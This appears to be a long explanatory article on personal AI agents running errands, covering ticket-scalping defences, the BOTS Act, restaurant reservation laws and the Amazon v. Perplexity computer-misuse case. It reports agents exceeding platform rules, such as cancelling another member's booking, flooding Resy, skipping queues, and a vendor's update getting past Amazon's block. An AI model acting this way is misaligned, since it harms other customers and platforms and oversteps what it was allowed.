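| The user's exact words | Bird and the traveller with the cancelled flight both asked for information. A paraphrase can easily turn a question into an order. |
| Permissions already in force | Robb's standing message setting changed the meaning of his case three weeks after the first reports. |
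| Model, agent software, versions and settings | Violation rates differ widely between models, and a safety setting can change the result again. |
| Who thought of the action | Sato designed the repeated holds at The RealReal. Bird's agent chose the cancellation. |
| The platform's rule, and what its server accepted | Without both, nobody can separate an exploit from a nuisance or a breach of contract. |
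| Evidence from the platform's logs | An agent's own report of what it did may be wrong. |
| Who lost something, and whether anyone restored it | The victim may be a stranger to both the user and the agent vendor. |
| How the case came to light | A journalist's test, a user's complaint and a company's audit each find different kinds of case. |

The database should also include near misses, such as an agent that notices a missing check, tells its user and doesn't exploit it. Such cases on real sites are unlikely to make the news, and recording only failures would make agents look more reckless than they are.

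The total number of errands would still be unknown. Agent vendors are best placed to supply it, because they can count how often their software attempts a booking. An open-source project such as OpenClaw may have no such count, because it runs on users' own machines. Platforms have logs that show which requests broke a rule and succeeded, but to find the agents' requests among them, a platform must be able to tell an agent from a customer or a reseller's script. Ticket sellers have been working on a version of that problem for years.

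## How did ticket sellers fight scalping bots, and what worked?

Ticket sellers have spent about twenty years trying to distinguish customers from resellers' bots. Resellers got past one test after another, usually by posing as more customers. The measures with the best reported results made it harder to create fake customers or resell tickets, whatever software the buyer used. Most of the evidence concerns Ticketmaster, the largest US ticket seller, and much of it comes from the company itself or from people suing it.

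### Puzzles and speed limits

In 2007, Ticketmaster's terms of use banned automated devices and commercial use, limited the number of tickets per transaction, and forbade visitors to request a ticketing page more than once every three seconds. These terms restrained only people who intended to follow them or feared a lawsuit, so the site also required each buyer to solve a CAPTCHA by retyping partly hidden characters. A CAPTCHA works as long as bots cannot read the characters.

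RMG Technologies sold brokers software for getting past these barriers. In *Ticketmaster L.L.C. v. RMG Technologies, Inc.* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California considered evidence from a former client who could run more than a hundred automated "workers" at once. They searched the site for tickets that met his criteria and alert him when they found any. Another client made more than 600,000 ticket requests in one day, when the limit of one request every three seconds allowed at most 28,800.

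The three-second rule is a rate limit, a cap on how often one visitor may send requests. To enforce it, a site must identify which requests come from the same visitor, but RMG advertised "stealth technology" that hid its clients' network addresses.

RMG's president argued that the program was just a web browser because a person had to operate it. The court called this claim specious and granted Ticketmaster a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the other side before trial. Ticketmaster's expert accepted that a person might have to set the program up, but said it then sent several requests a second by itself, which nobody could do by hand. An AI agent looking for two seats may never produce a log showing requests at that rate.

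Three years later, in *United States v. Lowson*, prosecutors charged four men behind Wiseguy Tickets with fraud and computer hacking. They alleged that the men had made over $25 million by buying and reselling more than 1.5 million tickets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster* (2010). By then, ticket sellers also blocked the network addresses of computers that seemed to be running bots, and made buyers' computers solve complex maths problems. The maths delays a single purchase only slightly, but the delays add up for anyone buying hundreds of tickets from a few machines.

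Wiseguy allegedly responded with a nationwide network of computers that posed as individual visitors and solved CAPTCHAs faster than a person could. It got nearly half of the 440 floor tickets on public sale for a Bruce Springsteen concert in July 2008. The owners, Kenneth Lowson and Kristofer Kirsch, could have gone to prison for several years. Pollstar's *Wiseguys Get Probation* reported that they instead each received two years' probation and 300 hours of community service, and that Lowson had to forfeit $1.2 million.

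Solving CAPTCHAs had become an ordinary business expense for well-funded resellers. In *Ticketmaster v. Prestige* (2018), a later lawsuit against resellers, Ticketmaster was still using CAPTCHAs and still complaining of bots, which by then were flooding its phone app as well as its website. CAPTCHAs do stop weaker software, such as Hannah Fry's agent Cass, which failed every one it encountered.

### Counting people

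A limit of two or four tickets per customer works only if each account or payment card belongs to a different person. In 2007, a lottery for New York Yankees playoff tickets limited each buyer to two, but Wiseguy got 1,924, the allowance for 962 people, according to All About Jazz's *Wiseguys indicted in 25 million online ticket ring*. Consumerist's *New York Attorney General Calls For Caps On Ticket Resale Prices* (2016) reported that one broker bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden within a minute of the sale opening, despite a four-ticket limit.

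The U2 example comes from *Obstructed View*, a January 2016 report by New York's Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman. In *Prepared Statement for the Record*, Schneiderman (2016) told the US Senate that bots had huge advantages over human buyers because they could buy faster and make thousands of purchases at once. His office found that three of the biggest bot users had bought more than 140,000 tickets to New York events in three years. Resellers' markups over face value averaged about 50% and sometimes exceeded 1,000%. Schneiderman also said that a single bot had bought over 15,000 U2 tickets nationwide in a day, though ABA Journal's *New York AG says ticket sales for concerts, sporting events* attributes that total to several buyers.

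Resellers could afford many extra accounts and cards; one bot user had more than $40 million in annual revenue. Ticket sellers began looking for details shared by supposedly separate customers. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, Ticketmaster checks whether purchases come from verifiable accounts with their own cards and network addresses, and sometimes sends a code to the buyer's phone. Such checks catch attackers who reuse these details across accounts. But in a case against a group of brokers, the agency alleged that they had acquired enough accounts, card numbers, addresses and phone numbers to look like thousands of customers.

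Device and behaviour checks look for signs that a visitor is a program, either in the visitor's computer or in how the visitor moves through the site. They depend on programs acting differently from people, and Schneiderman warned that sophisticated bots mimicked human behaviour very well. Outsiders can't tell how well the current checks perform. Live Nation (2025), Ticketmaster's parent company, told two senators in a letter that it does not publicly discuss its methods.

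Sometimes the seller did not enforce its own limits. In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster, alleging that they knowingly let brokers exceed the posted ticket limits. The FTC cited an internal review that found five brokers with 6,345 accounts and 246,407 concert tickets, and an email in which an executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". Live Nation replied in a letter that the agency had taken the email out of context, and denied relaxing limits for money. But it acknowledged that ticket companies had long let brokers hold several accounts, a practice it traced to the days when brokers paid people to stand in line. A per-account limit does little to restrain buyers who are allowed to open more accounts. In the same letter, the company restricted everyone, including brokers, to one account.

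### Waiting rooms and registration

A virtual waiting room holds visitors on a separate page and lets them into the sale in an order the seller chooses. Sending a request a split second before everyone else no longer helps, which makes the waiting room effective against an attacker whose main advantage is speed. A reseller can still put many accounts in line, so Ticketmaster scores accounts and moves the ones it believes belong to real fans towards the front.

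In *Testimony of Daniel M. Wall*, Wall (2026) told the Senate on Live Nation's behalf that account holders at the front of the queue were nearly twice as likely to attend the show as those at the end. He added that scalpers had begun sending tickets through a service that hides the transfer, so the original buyer appears to have attended. If many scalpers do this, the attendance figures overstate how well the queue works.

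Registration lets the seller check accounts before the sale, when it has more time to look at each one. This works only if the seller can recognise fake customers in advance. The most famous test was the November 2022 sale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, which used Ticketmaster's Verified Fan programme. According to Ticketmaster, more than 3.5 million people registered. The company sent codes to about 1.5 million and put the other 2 million on a waiting list.

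The site then received 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak, from bots and from fans who had no code. Ticketmaster slowed some sales and postponed others. It estimated that 15% of interactions on the site had problems, and some fans lost tickets already in their carts. Joe Berchtold, Live Nation's president, later told senators that bots had attacked the access-code servers for the first time in 400 Verified Fan sales, but had not obtained any tickets. The Record's *Senators slam Ticketmaster for reporting just one bot case to FTC* covered the hearing.

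If Berchtold was right, registration stopped the bots from buying tickets but not from disrupting the sale. Ticketmaster also said that less than 5% of the tour's tickets had gone on to the resale market, compared with 20–30% for sales without Verified Fan. It published that figure in the same month as the sale, months before the first concert, so the count missed any later resales.

Most fans would have been disappointed even without bots. At Ticketmaster's usual average of three tickets per buyer, the people who registered would have needed about 10.5 million tickets, but the whole tour had sold 2.4 million. Many seats at popular events never reach the public sale. Schneiderman's office found that organisers held back half of all tickets on average for industry insiders, special groups and holders of particular credit cards. At two Justin Bieber concerts in 2012, the public sale offered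 only 2,000 seats in an 18,000-seat arena.

### Identity checks and limits on resale

Passing an identity check under an invented identity is harder than creating an account. Ticketmaster now asks the owners of suspicious accounts to prove they are real people. Wall testified that well over 90% of the time, the owner doesn't try and the company closes the account. It had recently closed more than 2 million accounts through this process and related efforts. Some may have belonged to real fans who missed the message or did not want to hand over a document, and Wall did not estimate how many.

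Ticketmaster might have adopted identity checks sooner. The FTC alleges that in 2021 the company decided against using an outside identity-verification service because the service was "too effective". Identity checks have limits, since a reseller can pay real people to buy tickets. Pollstar (2026) reported that Ticketmaster's president, Saumil Mehta, said in April 2026 that human scalpers were also a problem and suggested ID and selfie checks before a sale as one way to deter them.

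Other measures target the reseller's profit, because scalpers buy tickets to resell them, not to see the show. Ticketmaster's SafeTix keeps a ticket inside the company's phone app with a barcode that changes frequently, so a buyer cannot resell a screenshot. Its Face Value Exchange lets an artist restrict transfers to a marketplace where sellers cannot charge more than the original price.

Billie Eilish's 2025 tour offers some of the best evidence that the exchange works. She used it wherever she could, but state law prevented it in New York, Illinois and Colorado. In those three states, buyers transferred every ticket to someone else in 40% of orders, compared with 5% where the exchange applied. Wall called such transfers a strong sign of a broker. The numbers come from Live Nation and cover a single tour, the three states may differ from the rest in other ways, and scalpers have tools for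 hiding transfers. Still, an eightfold difference would be hard to explain if the exchange had no effect.

Such restrictions also affect ordinary fans who fall ill or change their plans, and a ticket that works only in the seller's app can hinder competitors as well as scalpers. Berry (2026), in *Testimony of Brian Berry*, told the same Senate hearing that the Justice Department accuses Ticketmaster of using SafeTix to shut out rival marketplaces. Berry represents those marketplaces, which earn money from resale, so he has as clear an interest in the matter as Live Nation does.

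### What Live Nation counts as a bot

Wall testified that Ticketmaster blocked about 37 million bots a day in 2022, 227 million a day in 2024 and 566 million a day in the last quarter of 2025. In April 2026, Mehta put the figure at 20 billion a month, or roughly 667 million a day. The company also receives up to 25 million attempts to open an account each day and rejects 99.7% of them. It still accepts as many as 75,000 new accounts a day and cannot be sure that all of them belong to fans.

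These are the company's own counts, and Live Nation benefits from large numbers because it is defending itself against the claim that it tolerated brokers and is asking Congress for a broader ban on automated ticket buying.

It is also unclear what the company counts as a bot. Wall described bots as automated purchase scripts that can buy a ticket much faster than any human, but 566 million a day can hardly mean 566 million separate scripts. Live Nation calls the same figure "bot attacks" on its website. After the Eras sale, Ticketmaster reported 3.5 billion requests, and The Record described the traffic as 14 million fans and more than 3 billion bots. The unit is probably close to a blocked request, in which case the RMG client who made 600,000 requests in a day could have counted as 600,000 bots.

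A count of blocked requests goes up when attacks increase, but also when Ticketmaster gets better at detecting them or when a blocked program keeps retrying. The count also includes requests from any customers the site blocked by mistake. It leaves out every bot that got through, and Live Nation told the senators that a ticket company probably doesn't know when it has failed to stop one.

Some of the figures conflict. Wall said blocks had increased by more than 3,600% since 2022, but the daily figures he gave amount to a fifteen-fold rise, or about 1,400%. Live Nation said in an October 2025 letter that it had stopped over 6 billion fake accounts so far that year. Three months later, Wall told the Senate that the company had prevented more than one billion fake accounts in two years. He may have been counting something narrower, but he didn't say so.

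The increase in blocked attempts is easier to believe than its size. Ticketmaster claimed to have blocked more than 10 billion attempts in 2018, according to the advocacy group Sports Fans Coalition's *SFC Files with DOJ/FTC About Ticketing Policy*. That is about 27 million a day, not far below the 2022 figure, so most of the growth seems to have come after 2022.

### A scalper and a fan's agent

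Most of the defences affect scalpers and personal agents very differently. A scalper needs many tickets, which usually means many accounts, a great many requests and a way to resell. A personal agent acts for one customer who has a real account and payment card, wants two seats and plans to attend.

| Defence | Effect on one fan's agent |
|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | May stop the agent, but the fan can solve the puzzle and let it continue |
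| Purchase limit | None, because the fan wants fewer tickets than the limit allows |
| Rate limit | Little effect on a single purchase, but it can stop an agent that retries rapidly |
| Device and behaviour checks | May stop the agent, because it really is a program |
| Virtual waiting room | Takes away any advantage in speed, though the agent can wait for hours without getting bored |
| Registration before the sale | None, because the fan can register and receive a code |
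| Identity check | None on the purchase, because the fan can pass it, but the seller knows whose agent it is |
| Ticket tied to a phone or name | None, because the fan is going to the show |

Most of the measures in the table can fail to affect an agent running errands without harming other customers. The four-ticket limit exists to spread tickets among more people, and an agent that buys two seats for its user doesn't undermine that. Identity checks and resale restrictions would also remain useful if scalpers switched from scripts to AI agents, because a scalper with a thousand agents would still need a thousand plausible customers and a way to resell the tickets at a profit.

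Device and behaviour checks cause more trouble because they detect programs, and a fan's agent and a scalper's bot are both programs. A seller that blocks everything automated turns away genuine customers who use agents. If it exempts personal agents, resellers have a reason to disguise their bots as personal agents.

Rate limits would catch only agents that send many requests quickly, such as the one that flooded Resy with reservation attempts. Muse kept ten items on hold at The RealReal with about 30 renewals an hour, far below the 1,200 requests an hour that Ticketmaster's three-second rule would have allowed.

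Large numbers of well-behaved agents could also overload a sale. If everyone who registered for the Eras Tour had sent an agent to check for tickets every three seconds, the agents would have made 4.2 billion requests in an hour, more than the record 3.5 billion that Ticketmaster reported for the sale. Yet each agent would have obeyed the 2007 rule. A waiting room could reduce this load if it gave agents a time to return. Otherwise, each user would have a reason to let their agent keep checking, because everyone else's agent would be doing the same.

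None of the defences in the table was designed for what reportedly happened in Melbourne. Bird was a genuine member using his own account, so he would have passed an identity check, and his agent apparently needed very few requests. A scalping defence that detects programs might have stopped the agent, but it would not have stopped a person from sending the same cancellation.

Live Nation's proposed solution would ignore these differences. In its letter to the senators, the company argued that using any software that automates ticket purchases should be illegal, "period". Read literally, that would cover a fan's agent buying two seats as well as RMG's hundred workers.

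## Do laws against ticket and reservation bots cover a personal AI agent?

The main US law against ticket bots covers a personal AI agent only if the agent gets past a technical control that protects a ticket limit or a sale's purchasing rules. It then applies even if the user wanted just two seats and planned to attend. The law does not cover gym bookings, whatever flaw the agent uses. New York's law on restaurant reservations and the British and European rules on tickets concern people who resell for profit, so they would rarely apply to an errand.

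### What the BOTS Act forbids

The US law is the *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (BOTS Act), which contains separate bans on circumvention and resale.

The circumvention ban prohibits bypassing a "security measure, access control system, or other technological control or measure" on a website or online service, but only if the ticket issuer uses it to enforce posted purchase limits or "to maintain the integrity of posted online ticket purchasing order rules". The resale ban makes it unlawful to sell, or offer to sell, a ticket obtained by such circumvention. It applies to sellers who took part in the circumvention or could have controlled it, and to sellers who knew or should have known about it.

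Under the Act's text, a person can violate the circumvention ban without using a bot, reselling anything or exceeding a ticket limit. News reports tend to describe the law more narrowly. WSOC TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026), for example, described fines of up to $53,000 each time a broker exceeds ticket limits. The government has mostly used the Act in this way.

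The text is narrow in other respects. The limit or rule must be posted, so a ticket seller can't rely on an unpublished one. The control must also be technological, so a clause in the terms of service doesn't qualify. Congress did not define "circumvent", and "purchasing order rules" could mean rules about who buys first or any rules about placing an order. A posted rule that customers buy in queue order would fit either reading.

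Congress wrote the Act for large public events. It defines an "event" as a concert, play, sporting event, show "or similarly scheduled activity" at a venue that holds more than 200 people. The event must be open to the general public and have some connection with interstate commerce through its advertising or ticket sales.

The Act exempts people who use software to investigate violations or to research flaws in ticket sellers' controls for computer security. An agent that finds a flaw while shopping and uses it to buy seats is unlikely to qualify, because nobody asked it to do research.

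The FTC enforces the Act, and state attorneys general and other state consumer protection officers can also sue, including for damages on behalf of their residents. The Act has no provision for fans or ticket sellers to bring their own cases, so a fan who loses a seat to somebody's agent has to rely on the FTC or a state to act. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review. To collect a civil penalty, the government must also show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances fairly implied that knowledge.

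### Which controls count

The FTC defines protected controls broadly. In July 2026, it accused a Georgia ticket broker, Elite Events and Tickets, of bypassing controls at Ticketmaster, its competitor AXS and other sellers. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes Ticketmaster's checks on accounts and cards, as well as a simple drop-down menu that doesn't let buyers select more tickets than the limit.

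The menu matters for agents because it resembles the greyed-out dates on the imaginary gym's calendar. Ticketmaster's servers presumably enforce the limit too. But suppose a smaller ticket seller's server doesn't, and an agent using the API orders ten tickets without seeing the menu. The FTC could argue that the agent circumvented a technological measure. The user could reply that the control existed only on a page the agent never visited, so there was nothing to circumvent. The cases so far don't settle which argument is better, because the brokers in them allegedly got past working checks by pretending to be many customers.

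### How the government has used the Act

The government rarely enforced the Act for most of its history. The FTC brought only one round of enforcement before President Trump issued an executive order on ticketing in March 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026). That round, in 2021, targeted three New York brokers. Robertson reported in *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots* that they had bought more than 150,000 tickets and would pay a total of $3.7 million, or about $25 a ticket.

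In August 2025, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that the company and its affiliates had used more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts. The FTC said they bought at least 379,776 tickets for nearly $57 million in just over a year, then resold a portion of them for about $64 million. For one Taylor Swift concert, they allegedly bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts. The alleged circumvention was splitting one buyer's purchases across those accounts. Many of the accounts may have looked compliant on their own, because the limit was six tickets and they averaged fewer than six each.

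In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss the case. Key Investment Group had argued that the Act did not apply because the company does not use bots. In an opinion filed on 29 April, Chief Judge George Russell noted that the circumvention ban applies to "any person" and that its section of the US Code never mentions bots. He reasoned that the harm the Act addresses could be caused by bots, the humans who write their code, or people working together. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, and Senator Ben Ray Luján, who supported it, had told the court that they never understood it to cover bots alone.

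The broker also argued that Ticketmaster had condoned its purchases. Russell left that question of fact for later, but wrote that the Act applies no matter how strictly a ticket issuer enforces its policies. If other courts agree, an agent's user couldn't defend herself just by showing that the platform usually doesn't enforce its rules.

This was an early ruling by one trial court, and Russell had to accept the FTC's allegations as true in making it. His opinion cites 107,265 tickets and about $5.7 million in revenue, which are smaller figures than those in the FTC's announcement, and does not explain the difference. A constitutional challenge is also still pending. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al* (2026) records that the FTC asked Russell in May to reconsider his refusal to end it.

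The owners of Elite Events directed hundreds of ticket buyers, many of them abroad. The complaint alleges that they broke the limits at 2,431 events, got 86,869 tickets to those events and made more than $3.5 million in profit. A proposed settlement sets a civil penalty of $10.76 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $300,000 because the defendants could not afford the rest. The $300,000 comes to about $3.45 a ticket and is less than a tenth of the alleged profit. The defendants neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

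A much larger case followed on 15 October, when the Justice Department sued REPS & Company, a San Diego broker, and three of its executives. *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes* (Alston, 2026) reported that the company allegedly spent more than $1.3 billion on tickets to at least 83,000 events and made nearly $121 million in profit. For one Beyoncé concert, it allegedly used at least 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets. REPS had not publicly responded as of 17 October, according to WSOC TV.

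The defendants in all these cases are businesses that bought tickets in bulk. The circumvention ban is not limited to such businesses, but the government has shown no sign of pursuing individual fans.

### The case against Ticketmaster

The FTC and seven states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster in September 2025 over brokers and ticket limits, using the Act against the largest company it was meant to protect. They accuse the companies of profiting when brokers resold the tickets on Ticketmaster's own marketplace. In their *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the companies asked Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong in Los Angeles to throw out the case.

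By February, Judge Frimpong was already inclined not to dismiss the FTC's case against Live Nation. Kim (2026), in *Live Nation Fights Uphill To Nix FTC Suit Over Ticket Scalping*, reported that Live Nation's lawyers tried to change her mind at a hearing, arguing that the complaint did not identify specific tickets that scalpers had obtained by evading security measures. Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid* reported that when the FTC cited the Key Investment Group ruling, the lawyers replied that the ruling concerned the circumvention ban, while the claim against Live Nation rests on the resale ban. Frimpong refused to dismiss the case on 28 September. Houghton (2026), in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, quoted Ticketmaster's prediction that the lawsuit "will ultimately fail".

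In its formal answer, filed in October, Live Nation accused the FTC of trying to "flip the Act on its head" by punishing a ticket seller for what scalpers did (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). The company also warned of a perverse incentive, arguing that a seller that tries to stop scalpers faces liability under the Act, while a seller with no limits or defences faces none because there is nothing to circumvent.

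Live Nation reads the text correctly, but its conclusion does not follow. The resale ban applies only if the seller took part in the circumvention, could control it, or had reason to know of it. A company that tries in good faith to stop scalpers and fails does not obviously meet any of those conditions. But the FTC alleges that Ticketmaster knew about the circumvention and ignored it.

Live Nation argues that words such as "circumvent" are too vague to give fair notice when the FTC applies them to a ticket platform, a defence that could matter for agents. Russell rejected a vagueness argument from Key Investment Group, but that company allegedly used thousands of false names. A fan whose agent sent an unusual request to a ticket seller's server would have a more sympathetic version of the argument.

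The parties still disagree about which defences the court should hear. Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026) reports that on 19 November the FTC and the states asked Frimpong to strike ten of the twelve defences that remained in Live Nation's amended answer. The FTC has proposed a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation prefers 2 October 2028.

### Two seats within the limit

A fan might ask her agent to buy two seats at a concert in a 15,000-seat arena, where the posted limit is four tickets per customer. The agent would log in to her account, wait in the online queue, pick two seats and pay with her card.

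The concert is an event under the Act and the seller has posted a limit, but the agent has not circumvented anything, so it has complied with the Act. On Russell's reading, a fan does not break the law merely by using a program, and a broker who employs people instead of bots is still subject to it.

If the arena's terms of service forbid automated purchases, the fan has broken a contract, and the seller may cancel her tickets or close her account. Breaking those terms does not by itself violate the BOTS Act.

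The answer is less certain if the agent solves a CAPTCHA by itself. The seller could argue that the CAPTCHA enforces the four-ticket limit by stopping programs that would otherwise buy through hundreds of accounts. The fan could reply that she was never going to exceed the limit. The text slightly favours the seller, because the test is the purpose of the control, not whether this buyer wanted too many tickets. She could avoid the dispute by solving the CAPTCHA herself.

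The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) would prevent the two owners of Elite Events from sending the same agent on the same errand. It would forbid them to use "any automated software or automated computer system" at any time while buying or reserving event tickets. They also could not use services that help solve CAPTCHAs or ask anyone else to buy tickets for them. These terms go well beyond the Act and apply only to Elite and the people who work with it, but they show how Congress might word the general ban on automated buying that Live Nation wants.

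### Two seats from the front of the queue

Now suppose 40,000 people are ahead of the fan. The seller has posted a rule that customers buy in queue order and uses a waiting room to enforce it. The agent finds a way past the waiting room and buys two seats.

This time the agent has probably done what the Act forbids, because it got round the waiting room, a technological control the seller uses to maintain a posted rule about the order of purchase. Buying only a few tickets is not a defence, and neither is intending to go to the concert, although both would make a government lawyer less likely to pursue the fan.

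A seller that ranks its customers by a private score, as Ticketmaster does, may struggle to show that an agent broke a *posted* rule by moving ahead of some of them.

The Act also applies to persons, and an AI agent is not legally a person, so the FTC would have to show that the fan or the agent vendor did the circumventing. If the fan typed "get me two tickets" and knew nothing about the waiting room, the government would have trouble proving the knowledge that a civil penalty requires. It might have a stronger case against a vendor that knew its agent was skipping queues for thousands of users and did nothing. Russell's remark about the people who write a bot's code would help the government in that case, though he was thinking of code written for scalping.

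The resale ban could apply to the fan later if she learns that the agent got the seats by circumvention, then falls ill and offers them to strangers online. The Act has no exception for a fan who resells at face value.

### A gym class outside the booking window

In the last case, an agent books a class at the imaginary gym forty days ahead, despite the seven-day limit. The BOTS Act does not apply, even though the agent exploited a flaw and the fan buying two seats did not.

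A gym class with twenty places is not an event under the Act. The venue must hold more than 200 people, which only a very large gym might do. A lawyer could call the class a "similarly scheduled activity", but a members' class is not open to the general public, and gyms don't usually sell class places across state lines. The booking is therefore not an event ticket and the gym is not a ticket issuer, so the Act does not protect the gym's seven-day rule, however clearly the gym posts it.

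Cancelling another member's reservation is even further from what Congress had in mind. With stadium tickets too, a check that stops one fan from cancelling another's ticket exists to protect the other fan's property. It doesn't enforce a purchase limit, and calling it a rule about purchasing order would be a stretch. The BOTS Act would probably not apply to an agent that defeated such a check, although the agent might do more harm than one that jumped a queue. Computer-misuse law is the natural place to look for a remedy.

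### Restaurant tables

New York has a separate law for restaurants. Resellers had been taking free reservations at popular restaurants, often with bots, and selling them through third-party websites. The Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, in force since February 2025, bars third-party reservation services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with that restaurant. Each violation can cost the service up to $1,000. Florida and Illinois passed similar laws in 2025.

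These laws apply to marketplaces that sell reservations. They don't forbid using software to book a table, so a diner doesn't break them by having an agent reserve one for her own dinner. They also would not have applied to the user whose agent flooded Resy with reservation attempts, because he wasn't selling anything.

The agent's vendor faces a little more legal risk, because New York's definition of a reservation service is broad enough to include an app that arranges reservations at restaurants it does not own. A vendor that only books whatever table its user names is not listing or selling reservations in any ordinary sense. But if it advertised tables at particular restaurants, or charged users a fee for each hard-to-get booking, it would look much more like the businesses the state wanted to stop. The safest course for such a vendor is to get the restaurants' agreement.

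### Britain and the European Union

The UK made some bot purchases a crime in 2018, through the Breaching of Limits on Ticket Sales Regulations. The offence covers people who use software to buy more tickets than the seller allows, intending financial gain for themselves or someone else. Courts in England and Wales can impose an unlimited fine. The fan in the invented concert sale would not commit this offence even if her agent jumped the queue, because she bought fewer tickets than the limit and did not want to make money. The British rule is considerably more lenient toward personal agents on this point than the American one.

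A 2019 EU directive bans traders from reselling event tickets to consumers if the traders obtained them by using automated means to get round a purchase limit or another purchasing rule. The directive added this to the EU's list of commercial practices that are always unfair, and member states have had to apply the ban since May 2022. The ban covers only resale by traders, so it does not apply to a fan who keeps her tickets, however she bought them.

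| Law | What it targets | When an errand could fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| BOTS Act, circumvention ban | Getting past a control that protects a posted limit or purchasing rule | The agent jumps a queue, even for one seat |
| BOTS Act, resale ban | Selling tickets obtained by circumvention | The user knowingly resells a seat obtained that way |
| New York's reservation law | Listing, promoting or selling reservations without the restaurant's agreement | The agent vendor advertises or sells tables itself |
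| UK regulations of 2018 | Buying over the limit with software, for gain | The user wants extra tickets to sell at a profit |
| EU rule on unfair practices | Resale by a trader who used automation to get round purchasing rules | The user is a ticket trader |

Britain may come to rely less on rules about software. In November 2025, its government announced plans to ban reselling tickets above their original price. Like Ticketmaster's Face Value Exchange, a price cap would make scalping less profitable, regardless of what software bought the ticket.

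## Is the company behind the agent liable under computer-misuse law?

An agent vendor probably does not break the main US computer-misuse law if its agent works through a browser on the user's own computer and the vendor's servers never contact the platform. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, ruled this way in August 2026 in a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the law applies to AI agents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But Amazon's objection was that Perplexity's agent shopped in users' own accounts without permission. The court did not have to decide how the law applies when an agent exploits a flaw, and some of its reasons fit that situation badly.

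### What a platform has to prove

The law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a criminal statute against hacking that also lets victims sue. Amazon used the section on obtaining information from a computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's alert, lists what a platform must prove to win such a claim:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
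2. It had no authorisation, or it went beyond the authorisation it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The computer was a "protected" one, which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet.
5. The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

If an agent cancelled a stranger's place at the imaginary gym, the gym could easily show that its server was a protected computer and that the agent got information back from it. The loss would be harder to prove. A place in a spin class is worth perhaps $20, so the gym would have to include the cost of investigating the cancellation and restoring the record, which the Act allows. It would also have to show that the vendor, and not just the member, had accessed its server, which is where Amazon's case failed.

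### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that the Ninth Circuit called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which analyse it and return an instruction for the browser to carry out. The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers.

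To Amazon, these requests look much like the customer's own. Perplexity declined to make them recognisable with a user-agent string, a label that a browser sends to identify itself.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. PPC Land, an online-marketing news site, summarises Amazon's account of what followed. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent a cease-and-desist letter, and sued on 4 November. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was doing the shopping.

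On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction after finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the CFAA and the similar California statute, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. She refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal, but eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that she gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to do so. That court paused the injunction later in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so the ban never took effect.

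### The precedent that helped Amazon

Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage several social networks together. In 2008, it offered users a reward for promoting the site, and with those users' permission, its software sent messages to their Facebook friends. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its network addresses, but Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

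In Facebook v. Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook users' permission was arguably enough at first, but that Power also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook had told it to stop. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and is thrown out of the bank for bringing a shotgun. To return, he would need the bank's permission as well as his friend's.

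Amazon's case seemed to have the same facts: users who consented, a platform that refused, a technical block, and a company that got round it. In April, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Law360's running record of the case, *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. But at the June hearing, one appeal judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a law passed decades before AI agents existed.

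### Why the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity

The panel vacated the injunction on 4 August. Its members were Circuit Judges Milan Smith and Eric Tung and District Judge John Hinderaker (SCC Online, 2026). Smith wrote the opinion, which depends on the meaning of "accesses".

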